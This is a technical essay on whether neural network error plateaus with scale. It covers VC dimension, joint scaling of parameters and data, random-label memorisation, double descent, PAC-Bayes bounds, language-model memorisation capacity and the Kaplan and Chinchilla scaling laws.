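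A class can even have infinite VC dimension and still be learned at an exponential rate. Suppose the inputs are divided into separate groups of one point, two points, three points and so on, and the class contains every classifier that labels points yes in at most one group and no everywhere else. The VC dimension is infinite because the class shatters every group, and there are groups of every size. The rate is exponential because one example labelled yes identifies the group, which leaves only finitely many classifiers.

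These results cover only the realisable case, which excludes text. They also do not always give better rates than the VC theory. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d in which, for any given algorithm, a single distribution keeps the error above a constant times d/n at infinitely many sample sizes. A proof of that kind for real networks and real text would support step 3. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) notes that such lower bounds are stronger than the usual ones and harder to prove, because the distribution must stay the same as n grows. Without such a proof, we have to find out by experiment whether error rises with network size on a fixed dataset, and some experiments have found double descent, where error rises with size and then falls again.

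### Growing the network and the data together

To see what the VC theory implies for joint scaling, suppose that the approximation error is W^(−1/2), so that a network with four times as many parameters has half the approximation error. Suppose also that the VC dimension is proportional to W, that the bound on estimation error is tight, and that all constants equal 1. The error above the irreducible level is then

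excess error = W^(−1/2) + √(W/n)

The first term falls as the network grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

−½W^(−3/2) + ½W^(−1/2)n^(−1/2) = 0

Multiplying by 2W^(3/2) gives W/√n = 1, so the best number of parameters is W = √n. At that size both terms equal n^(−1/4), and the excess error is 2n^(−1/4). This falls towards zero as n grows, so the total error does not plateau above the irreducible error.

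The same formula contains all three cases, as some sample values show:

| Examples | 100 parameters | 10,000 parameters | 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.200 | 1.01 | 10.0 |
| 10^8 | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.101 |
| 10^12 | 0.100 | 0.0101 | 0.002 |

Each column levels off, because the network is fixed. The middle row falls and then rises, because the data is fixed. Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where W = √n, the error drops by a factor of ten at each step. (Values above 1 are vacuous if the quantity is an error rate.)

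Returns still diminish steeply. Halving the excess error takes 16 times as many examples and four times as many parameters. Training compute grows roughly as the product of the two, so the first halving takes about 64 times as much compute, and a second takes another factor of 64.

The conclusion does not depend on the exponent of one half. If the approximation error falls as W^(−a) for any positive a, the best size is n^(1/(2a+1)) and the excess error falls as n^(−a/(2a+1)). For a = 0.1, the excess error falls very slowly, as about n^(−0.083), but it has no floor. A faster-growing VC dimension doesn't create a floor either. If networks became so deep that their VC dimension grew as W², the best size in the original example would be n^(1/3), and the error would fall as n^(−1/6).

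The assumption about approximation error matters more. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (2020) shows that if the class of functions to approximate has infinite VC dimension, the rate of approximation can be arbitrarily bad, even when the input distribution is the same for networks of every size. So a power law such as W^(−1/2) depends on the task and can fail. If it failed, progress would be slower, but a plateau would require the approximation error to stay above some positive level however large the network became.

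The formula is a poor guide to how large a network should be. For the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, it gives about 4 million parameters, while Meta used roughly 100,000 times as many. The formula leaves out constants, but a discrepancy this large also suggests that √(W/n) greatly overstates the estimation error of real networks.

The plateau argument is stronger if parameters and data grow in fixed proportion, as they roughly do in practice, because √(W/n) then stays constant. At Llama's ratio of 38.5 tokens per parameter, it stays at 0.16, which is a floor in the formula. If the estimation error of real networks behaved like this, developers' results would stop improving. But the error would start to fall again if they let the data grow faster than the network. Because the floor depends on the choice of W, it is not a limit on scaling as long as more data is available.

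### Letting the data choose the size

Choosing W = √n required knowing how fast the approximation error falls, which nobody knows in advance for a real task. Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed structural risk minimisation, which doesn't require this knowledge. The learner arranges its hypothesis classes in a sequence, each containing the one before, and finds the lowest training error in each. It then adds a penalty based on the VC bound to each error and picks the class with the lowest total. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes this use of the bound and notes that convergence in practice is often much faster than the bound indicates.

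If the penalty is √(W/n), a network with 10,000 parameters trained on 10,000 examples has a penalty of 1, so no reduction in training error could justify choosing it. With 100 million examples the penalty falls to 0.01, and choosing the same network is justified if it lowers the training error by more than 0.01. Using VC theory in this way therefore leads to choosing larger models as the data grows.

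A method is universally consistent if its error approaches the irreducible error as n grows, whatever the distribution of the data. According to Bousquet and colleagues, the first proof that such methods exist dates from 1977 and used local averages, such as the average label of an input's nearest neighbours. Structural risk minimisation is another way to achieve universal consistency. András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved in 1993 that neural networks with one hidden layer are universally consistent if training minimises the error on the data and the number of hidden units k grows without limit, but slowly enough that k log n/n goes to zero. Their result rules out a plateau under those conditions, and its proof uses the finite VC dimension of each network in the sequence.

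Consistency does not guarantee that error falls quickly. For any learning algorithm and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's error falls no faster than that rate. Faragó and Lugosi also assume that training finds the best fit to the data. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that even deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold units can fit a set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They add that this is a worst-case result and does not mean that training problems in practice are hard.

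### Compute as the fourth power of improvement

Thompson and colleagues use statistical theory to derive a minimum rate at which training compute must grow as error falls. They consider overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples. To stay overparameterised, a network must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n, so training compute grows at least as n². In statistical theory, root mean squared error generally falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. The network must also be at least four times larger, so compute rises by a factor of at least 16. In general, compute grows at least as the fourth power of the factor by which error is reduced.

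This argument works only if estimation error keeps falling while the number of parameters grows as fast as the data. At the plain VC rate of √(W/n), the error would not fall at all. Thompson and colleagues attribute the difference to regularisation, meaning anything in the training procedure that favours simpler solutions. In linear regression with d variables, of which only s matter, ordinary fitting has an error of order √(d/n). The Lasso, which penalises the use of many variables, reduces this to √(s log d/n). In their simulation, a model given only the 10 relevant variables needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. The full model, with 1,000 variables, needed 1,500 observations with ordinary fitting and 175 with the Lasso. The full model had the same raw capacity under both methods, so raw capacity could not have determined how much data it needed.

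The fourth power also depends on how error is measured. Mean squared error is the square of root mean squared error, so it can fall as 1/n, and the same reasoning then gives only a second power.

Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 research papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks, and their data pointed to a need for much more computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the computation for one pass through a network grew as about the ninth power of the improvement in error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. A second measure, hardware capacity multiplied by training time, grew as about the fourteenth power. They projected that lowering the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computation and cost around $100 billion at the prices of the time.

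All these relationships are power laws, and none has a floor. They imply, however, that progress from scaling alone would stop when the money ran out, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that deep learning must become more efficient or give way to other methods. Where progress would stop depends on the exponent and the rate of technical progress, neither of which follows from VC dimension. They estimate that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. Their projections were also very sensitive to the form of the curve. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law but put the computation needed for 5% error 100 million times higher.

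### Information from one more example

Stone's bound on the information in one more training example, ½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits, comes from estimating an average. The standard error of the mean of n measurements is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement. If the estimate has a Gaussian distribution, its entropy (its uncertainty in bits) is a constant plus the base-2 logarithm of the standard error. Going from n to n + 1 measurements lowers this entropy by the amount in Stone's bound.

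The bound is therefore the 1/√n law written in logarithms. Each doubling of the data adds half a bit, which means it divides the standard error by √2. A million examples provide about 10 bits and a trillion about 20, and the standard error keeps falling towards zero.

By contrast, the fitted curve in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* levels off near 95%. It describes scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute falls as compute to the power −0.554, so each gain is about 28% of the one before. If one tenfold increase added 2 percentage points, all the later ones together would add less than 1. Gains that shrink this fast have a finite sum, so the ceiling is part of the formula chosen for the fit. Scores on the test must level off in any case, because they cannot exceed 100%.

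Stone claims that the bound applies to any task and any number of parameters. The derivation doesn't support this, because it concerns a single average. Suppose a learner has to memorise random yes/no labels for 1,000 unrelated points. Each new point provides one full bit, so the total is 1,000 bits, but Stone's formula allows about 5. A language model has many separate things to learn, and the first text on a new subject can provide more information than another text on a familiar one.

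### Functions that a small class cannot approximate

In *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025) connect VC dimension to approximation error, which the classical theory treats separately. They point out that the limit on labellings that makes learning possible also prevents a network from producing most labellings.

Their framework fixes m data points and draws the correct label of each point independently from some probability distribution. If every labelling is equally likely, each function in the class is wrong on half the points on average. As m grows, the probability that a given function does much better than this falls exponentially, while the number of labellings the class can produce grows only polynomially. So for large m, it is very unlikely that any function in the class does much better than chance.

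For 2,000 points in a plane, straight lines can produce at most about 4 million labellings. By Kůrková and Sanguineti's theorem, the probability that a given line has an error below 40% is at most e^(−40). Multiplying this bound by the number of labellings gives a probability of less than 2 in 100 billion that at least one line has an error below 40%.

This is a real limit on approximation, but random labels are an odd standard for a learning system. They contain no pattern, so fitting them would not help a network on new points. Kůrková and Sanguineti stress that the outcome changes when the distribution of tasks is far from uniform. If the likely labellings lie close to some function in the class, even a small network can approximate nearly all of them. They conclude that the match between the network and its tasks matters as much as the architecture.

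They also note that more depth and width can reduce the typical approximation error, but that a guarantee then requires more examples. This is the same trade-off as in the calculation for joint scaling. For the very large networks now in use, they suggest that errors may no longer concentrate around a high value, and that the classical guarantee of learning may be lost too.

### The lookup table

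The absence of a plateau would not prove that scaling leads to general intelligence. Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* considers a common argument that larger language models will lead to human-level AI. According to this argument, perfect prediction of the next word would require solving every other problem in AI, and the performance of language models is improving smoothly towards a sufficiently high level. Skalse's counterexample is a lookup table that stores every context in its training data with the words that followed, and gives all words the same probability after any other context. With enough data and storage, the table's loss approaches the irreducible loss of text without levelling off above it, yet nobody expects the table to produce a general intelligence.

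To see what "enough" would mean, suppose that the table uses only the last ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are then 10^50 possible contexts. Even if only one in 10^30 were a plausible piece of text, 10^20 would remain, more than six million times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's training data.

The table's error can also follow a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares two cases for a learner that masters situations one by one. If K situations are equally common, the unmastered fraction after D examples is e^(−D/K). If their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the fraction falls as a power of D with exponent −β/(1 + β). This is because after D examples the learner has typically met the situations with a frequency above about 1/D, and the total probability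 of the rest is of order D^(−β/(1+β)). For β = 0.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. On logarithmic axes this curve is a straight line, like the published scaling curves, although the learner never generalises from one situation to another.

The practical question is therefore how quickly the error falls and how much data and compute that takes. Skalse considers it unclear whether language models can reach the required level with practical amounts of either. Marcus grants that current models are not literally lookup tables and can generalise to some degree, but VC dimension does not measure how well they generalise. A class of lookup tables with room for K yes/no answers has a VC dimension of K. Tables with 2.6 × 10^15 entries therefore match the rough estimate of Llama 3.1 405B's VC dimension, yet they can only guess on contexts they have not stored.

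## Experiments on whether capacity predicts error

The lookup table proves that capacity alone cannot determine error, but capacity might still account for most of the differences in error between real networks. Since 2016, researchers have tested this by training one network on different data and by training networks of different sizes on the same data. Later experiments measured how much information a trained network can store.

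### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks on the same photographs with random labels. Random labels leave no pattern to learn, because one photograph's label gives no information about another's. Intuitively, training on them should fail, or at least be much slower.

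It did neither. The table gives results for networks trained without explicit regularisation. All four also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
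| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Zhang and colleagues did not change the learning rate or any other setting for the random labels. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as on the true labels. The networks could also fit photographs with scrambled pixels and images of pure noise. A network can memorise wrong labels and still learn something from the right ones. When some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels towards 90%, the error rate expected from guessing.

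An Inception network nearly fit random labels on a much larger dataset, ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 95.20% accuracy on the training photographs and 0.11% on new ones, where guessing gives 0.1%. With true labels and no regularisation, the same architecture classified 59.80% of new photographs correctly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. Their CIFAR-10 inputs had 2,352 values, so 102,352 weights would be enough for all 50,000 photographs. The smallest network in the table has almost 12 times as many, so it is unsurprising that networks of this size can represent random labels. The theorem does not show whether ordinary training would find such weights, but the experiment showed that it does so quickly.

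### Explanations that the random labels rule out

The two Inception networks belong to the same hypothesis class, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples is the same for both. If it holds for every data distribution, it must be at least 90 points here, so even with better constants or a cleverer proof, it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

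The same reasoning applies to Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a class can match random yes/no labels on the actual training inputs. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the inputs, but it does not depend on the true labels. Since the networks can match random labels almost perfectly, Zhang and colleagues expect their Rademacher complexity to be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound useless. They also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's result can change when one example is replaced, because it depends only on the procedure, which was the same for true and random labels.

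Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either. Weight decay penalises large weights, and data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the photographs. With both, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05%, against 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet regularisation mattered more, raising test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. But a network with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, still learned 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. (AlexNet was an exception: with weight decay, it failed to converge on random labels.)

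These results undermine the VC dimension as an explanation of why networks work on new data. Zhang and colleagues varied the data rather than the network's size, so the results don't show that larger networks work better. They also don't directly test step 3 of the plateau argument, that estimation error eventually outweighs the gains from growth.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested the effect of model size with the amount of data fixed. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They left the first layer's weights at random values and trained only the output weights. As they added first-layer units, called features, test error fell and then rose, as the classical theory predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features,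 just enough to fit every training example, where the model had no predictive ability.

Beyond the peak, error fell again, to below the best result of any smaller model. The point where a model can first fit all its training data is called the interpolation threshold. Belkin and colleagues named the overall pattern double descent. They found a similar curve for ordinary networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. The threshold was near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), which equals the number of examples times the ten outputs.

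Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a larger class contains smoother functions that fit the same data. At the threshold, essentially only one function fits the examples exactly, and it may need large weights that nearly cancel each other. With more features, many functions fit exactly, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting ten points on a graph. With 40 random features, the coefficients had a scaled norm of about 695, and the curve was jagged. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159, and the curve looked smooth. Adding functions to the class therefore lowered the error, although it would have raised a VC bound.

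The size of the weights cannot fully explain test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a linear method that picks the smallest weights giving an exact fit. A preprocessing step raised the norm of the weights from about 220 to 390, yet halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Belkin and colleagues also calculated the error for infinitely many features, and it was lower than for any finite number. The second descent therefore levels off too. With fixed data, a growing network's error approaches that of its infinite version, which depends on the data and on which of the exact fits training tends to find. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows this with polynomials fitted to noisy samples of simple curves. The number of terms had to be tuned carefully below the threshold, but far above it almost any number worked, and how strongly the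 set-up favoured simple, low-degree terms mattered more.

Double descent also appears in modern networks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained each version for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10. With 15% of the labels made random, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the network grew. Without added noise, a peak still appeared on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10 the error levelled off near the threshold and then fell again. Someone who had tested only networks up to that size could have mistaken the temporary plateau for a permanent one.

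Nakkiran and colleagues locate the peak in test error using a training procedure's effective model complexity, which they define as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Unlike the VC dimension, this depends on the data and on how long training lasts. They propose that increasing this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error only when the two numbers are close. They therefore expect test error to peak during training too, because longer training raises the effective complexity of a fixed network. They found such peaks in large networks trained on noisy labels.

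More data can also make a model worse, because it moves the threshold towards larger models. In an experiment with transformers that translated German into English, some model sizes did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. The proposal is still informal, because Nakkiran and colleagues choose the cut-off for "roughly zero" by rule of thumb and have no formula for the width of the range around the threshold where performance can get worse. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that theorists have since described the curve rigorously for linear regression and other tractable models, but a complete theory is still missing.

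### When larger networks do worse

The peak comes largely from noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports an experiment with two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST digits. Without label noise, test error fell steadily as the networks became wider, and it peaked only after the experimenters made 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. A five-layer network on CIFAR-10 showed a peak without added noise, which the paper suggests may come from labelling errors already in that dataset. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise concludes that a peak at the threshold does not always occur in deep learning.

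Regularisation can remove the peak even when there is noise. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* for linear regression with independent inputs of equal variance, where a model of size d uses d random combinations of the inputs. If the penalty on large coefficients is tuned optimally for each size, expected test error never rises as the model grows.

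The table shows one case with 1,000 inputs, 500 training examples and a noise variance of 0.05. The figures are mean squared errors on new data, calculated from the standard formulas for large samples. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.05.

| Size of model | Ordinary fitting | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 250 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 490 | 31 | 0.87 |
| 750 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
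| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With ordinary fitting, a model of size 490 is about 30 times worse than one that has learned nothing. The best penalty removes the peak but makes almost no difference to the largest model. The reversal therefore happens because ordinary fitting fails near the threshold, and a different procedure can avoid it with the same number of examples.

The 2020 paper also tested five-layer image networks on CIFAR-100. With the best weight decay for each size, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew, though no single setting was best for every size. The proof does not extend to every kind of data. For one artificial two-dimensional distribution, the expected error rises slightly even with the best penalty, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two.

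Stopping training early has a similar effect, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, says the peak appears when developers use neither early stopping nor regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such practices may be why double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models. Another reason may be that the largest datasets keep networks below the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need about a billion parameters to exactly fit ImageNet, which has about a million examples and a thousand outputs for each. That estimate is for matching every output, though, and Zhang and colleagues' Inception network got 99.53% of the training labels right with far fewer parameters.

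Step 3 is therefore true of some networks in a limited range of sizes. It does not hold in general when networks grow and the data stay fixed, because the error can fall again beyond the threshold, and a well-chosen penalty may prevent the rise. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

### Seven tests for a generalisation bound

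After 2016, theorists looked for bounds that take account of the trained network or its data. Many of these bounds had problems. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, cite a finding by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter that some bounds based on the size of the weights increased with more training data, while the measured error fell. Valle-Pérez and Louis propose seven requirements for a theory of generalisation to make comparisons more systematic.

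The table compares them with VC bounds and a bound of their own. VC bounds depend on the architecture and the number of examples, and their entries in the table follow from this.

| Requirement | VC bounds | Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Higher predicted error for more complex data | Fail: same value for all data | Meets it |
| Right rate of improvement with more examples | Fail: same rate for every dataset | Meets it |
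| Differences between architectures | Fail: follow parameters and depth, which are poor guides | Meets it |
| Differences between training algorithms | Fail: ignore the algorithm | Does not meet it |
| A value close to the true error | Fail: vacuous for large networks | Meets it |
| Quick to compute | Meet it, up to constants | Promising |
| Rigorous proof | Meet it | Promising |

Random labels are an extreme case of the first requirement. VC bounds have difficulty meeting the third requirement, because the error of sufficiently large networks depends only weakly on the number of parameters, as Valle-Pérez and Louis note, whereas the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to that number.

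Their own bound belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which gives each function in the class a weight before training instead of treating all functions alike. The weight here is the probability that the network computes that function when its parameters are random. Let P be the total probability of all functions that label the n training examples correctly. For yes/no labels, leaving out small terms, the bound is

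−ln(1 − test error) ≤ ln(1/P) / n

If P is 2^(−n/10), test error is at most about 7%. For a typical random labelling, P is no more than about 2^(−n), because there are 2^n possible labellings and their probabilities add up to 1. The upper bound on test error is then at least about 50%, the error of guessing. Because P depends on the labels, the bound can distinguish the two cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

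Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments. They trained each of 19 architectures, from simple fully connected networks to ResNet50, on each of five image datasets, using training sets of different sizes. The bound stayed below 100% and tracked the measured differences between datasets and architectures reasonably well. It also gave usable estimates of how fast error falls as data grows. However, they acknowledge that the bound does not capture the effect of a network's width, so it cannot be used to determine whether widening a network will reduce its error.

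### A defence of the classical theory

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that double descent also occurs outside neural networks and dates back at least three decades, to work by the physicist Manfred Opper. Belkin and colleagues showed it in random forests, which average many decision trees, and Wilson reproduces it with a linear model and a ResNet18. He adds that PAC-Bayes bounds can follow the second descent, because larger models beyond the threshold have a similar training error but can be more compressible. A bound based on compressed size can therefore fall as the number of parameters rises.

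This kind of bound is similar to the counting bound for Llama. If we fix a code for functions before seeing the data, and the trained network can be described in K bits of that code, then K replaces the 16W bits of the parameter file, and the gap is at most about √(K ln 2 / 2n).

For random CIFAR-10 labels, K cannot be small. Anyone with the photographs can recover all 50,000 labels from a network that fits them, so the network's description must hold about as much information as the labels do, which is 50,000 × log₂ 10, or 166,000 bits. The bound is then at least 107 percentage points, and no valid bound could be below the true gap of 90. A network trained on the real labels may have a shorter description. If one could compress it to 10,000 bits, the bound would be about 26 points.

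So Zhang and colleagues' experiment refutes explanations that ignore the labels, not learning theory in general, and Wilson is right that older tools can take the labels into account. But his defence doesn't justify using the VC dimension to predict error, or inferring a higher error from a larger class. It is also of limited use for forecasting returns to scaling, because we can find out how far a network compresses only after training it. The bound doesn't explain why training finds compressible functions, or predict whether it will keep finding them in larger networks.

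### How much a language model can store

In practice, a network's capacity is the amount of information that training puts into it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* using data that a model can only memorise. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. Since the data have no pattern, a model can predict a training sequence better than chance only if it has stored some of it. If a trained model gave every correct token a probability of one half, for example, specifying the sequence would take only 64 more bits, so the model would have stored 640.

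Morris and colleagues trained transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random datasets of increasing size. The amount the models stored rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter was a 16-bit number, and using 32-bit numbers raised this only to 3.83. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences.

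These figures are lower limits, because a model trained with a better method might store more. They also vary between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the method with its own small transformers and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter, again with capacity growing nearly linearly with the number of parameters. Earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, using made-up facts, found about 2 bits per parameter. The evidence that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular constant.

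The VC dimension is defined using the inputs that are easiest to fit and parameters that are exact real numbers, whereas Morris and colleagues used random inputs and the parameters that ordinary training found. VC theory for ReLU networks has capacity per parameter growing with depth, but their one-layer models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter and their eight-layer models about 3.3. The rough VC estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 6,500 labels per parameter, about 1,800 times the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in their own models.

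Using 3.6 bits instead of 16 in the counting bound for Llama would lower the bound from 0.38 to 0.18. But this would not be a valid proof, because the bound needs an upper limit on the information in the trained parameters, and the experiment provides a lower limit on what they can hold.

However much text it reads, a network of fixed size has capacity for only a limited number of isolated facts, meaning facts it cannot work out from others. A larger network can store proportionally more, so for storage alone, the returns to size do not diminish. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

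Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text and measured how much a model stored about particular passages beyond what a better-trained reference model could predict. This amount rose with the size of the dataset and then fell. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, and dropped quickly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model without room to store passages individually has to share information between them, which makes it learn general patterns. Models trained on the largest datasets, which had been deduplicated, could complete passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen.

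Llama 3.1 405B is far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 1.5 trillion bits, less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. If each token contained just one bit that the model could not predict from general patterns, storing those bits would take more than 4 trillion parameters. This calculation extrapolates from models at least 20,000 times smaller, but the capacity per parameter would have to be over ten times higher to change the conclusion. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, the number of bits available per token stays the same, so larger models trained this way come no closer to the threshold where double descent occurs.

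## Scaling experiments

A scaling experiment directly measures how test loss changes as the network, the training data or both grow, so its result does not depend on any theory of capacity. Researchers first fix the architecture, the mixture of training text, and rules for choosing every other setting at each size. They then train a series of models, from tiny to fairly large, and measure each one's loss on unseen text. Finally, they fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

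A curve's close fit to the data used to produce it is little evidence that it will predict other results, so its predictions need to be checked. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes two ways to do this: leaving some sizes out of the fit to see whether the curve predicts them, and repeating runs from different random starting points to see how much of the variation in loss is due to chance.

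### Learning curves in four fields

For *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) ran scaling experiments at Baidu on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they searched for the network size with the lowest error on a fixed set of new examples, so the networks grew along with the data.

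In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the number of examples. Earlier theory gave exponents of −0.5 or −1, which are also the rates in the VC bounds, but the measured exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of −0.5, about seven times as much with −0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with −0.07. The classical bounds greatly overestimate the size of the error, and their rates also overestimate how quickly more data reduces it.

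Hestness and colleagues compared fixed-size networks with joint scaling of network size and data in a translation experiment. They trained two networks, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on growing amounts of German-English text. Both learning curves matched a power law plus a constant to within 0.6%, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. When the researchers instead used the best network size for each amount of data, the exponent was about −0.128. The fixed networks improved faster at first, but each was approaching its own error floor.

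Better architectures and training methods lowered the error curves without making them steeper. The best network size grew more slowly than the data, in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power between 0.5 and 1. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to level off once irreducible error dominates.

### Transformers from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made scaling laws central to the planning of language models. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as the other factors were not the bottleneck, test loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

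| Quantity | Exponent | Loss after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 95% of previous value |
| Training tokens | −0.095 | 94% |
| Compute, well allocated | −0.050 | 97% |

These formulas include no minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trends at the largest scales they tested, but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

Their results also bear on VC dimension, because they varied the shape of the network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, although the deeper network has about nine times the VC dimension by the hard-attention formula of Yang and colleagues. Changing the number of parameters, by contrast, had a large effect on the loss.

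Increasing parameters or data alone brought a performance penalty that depended on the ratio N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An eightfold increase in parameters needed only about five times as much data to avoid the penalty. When Kaplan and colleagues used all of their largest dataset, they observed no overfitting, "except possibly for the very largest models". They went through that dataset more than five times during training.

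### How to divide the compute

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger network, with the number of parameters N growing as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of training tokens D as compute to the power 0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reached a different answer. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

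Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all models and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have had a lower loss. Their method therefore understated what a model can learn from a short run, which helped to make extra data look less valuable than extra parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, because they found that the best loss for a given amount of compute follows a slightly curved line on logarithmic axes, so a trend fitted to very small models differs from one fitted to large models.

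"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best division of compute between parameters and training data in three ways. The first was to train each size of model for several lengths of time and record which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the size of the model within each. The third was to fit a formula to all the final losses. The three methods found that the best number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

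In the second method, loss fell and then rose as the network grew. Compute was fixed, so doubling the network halved the text it could train on, and beyond some size, training on less text raised the loss more than the added parameters lowered it. VC theory suggests a similar reversal, but for a different reason.

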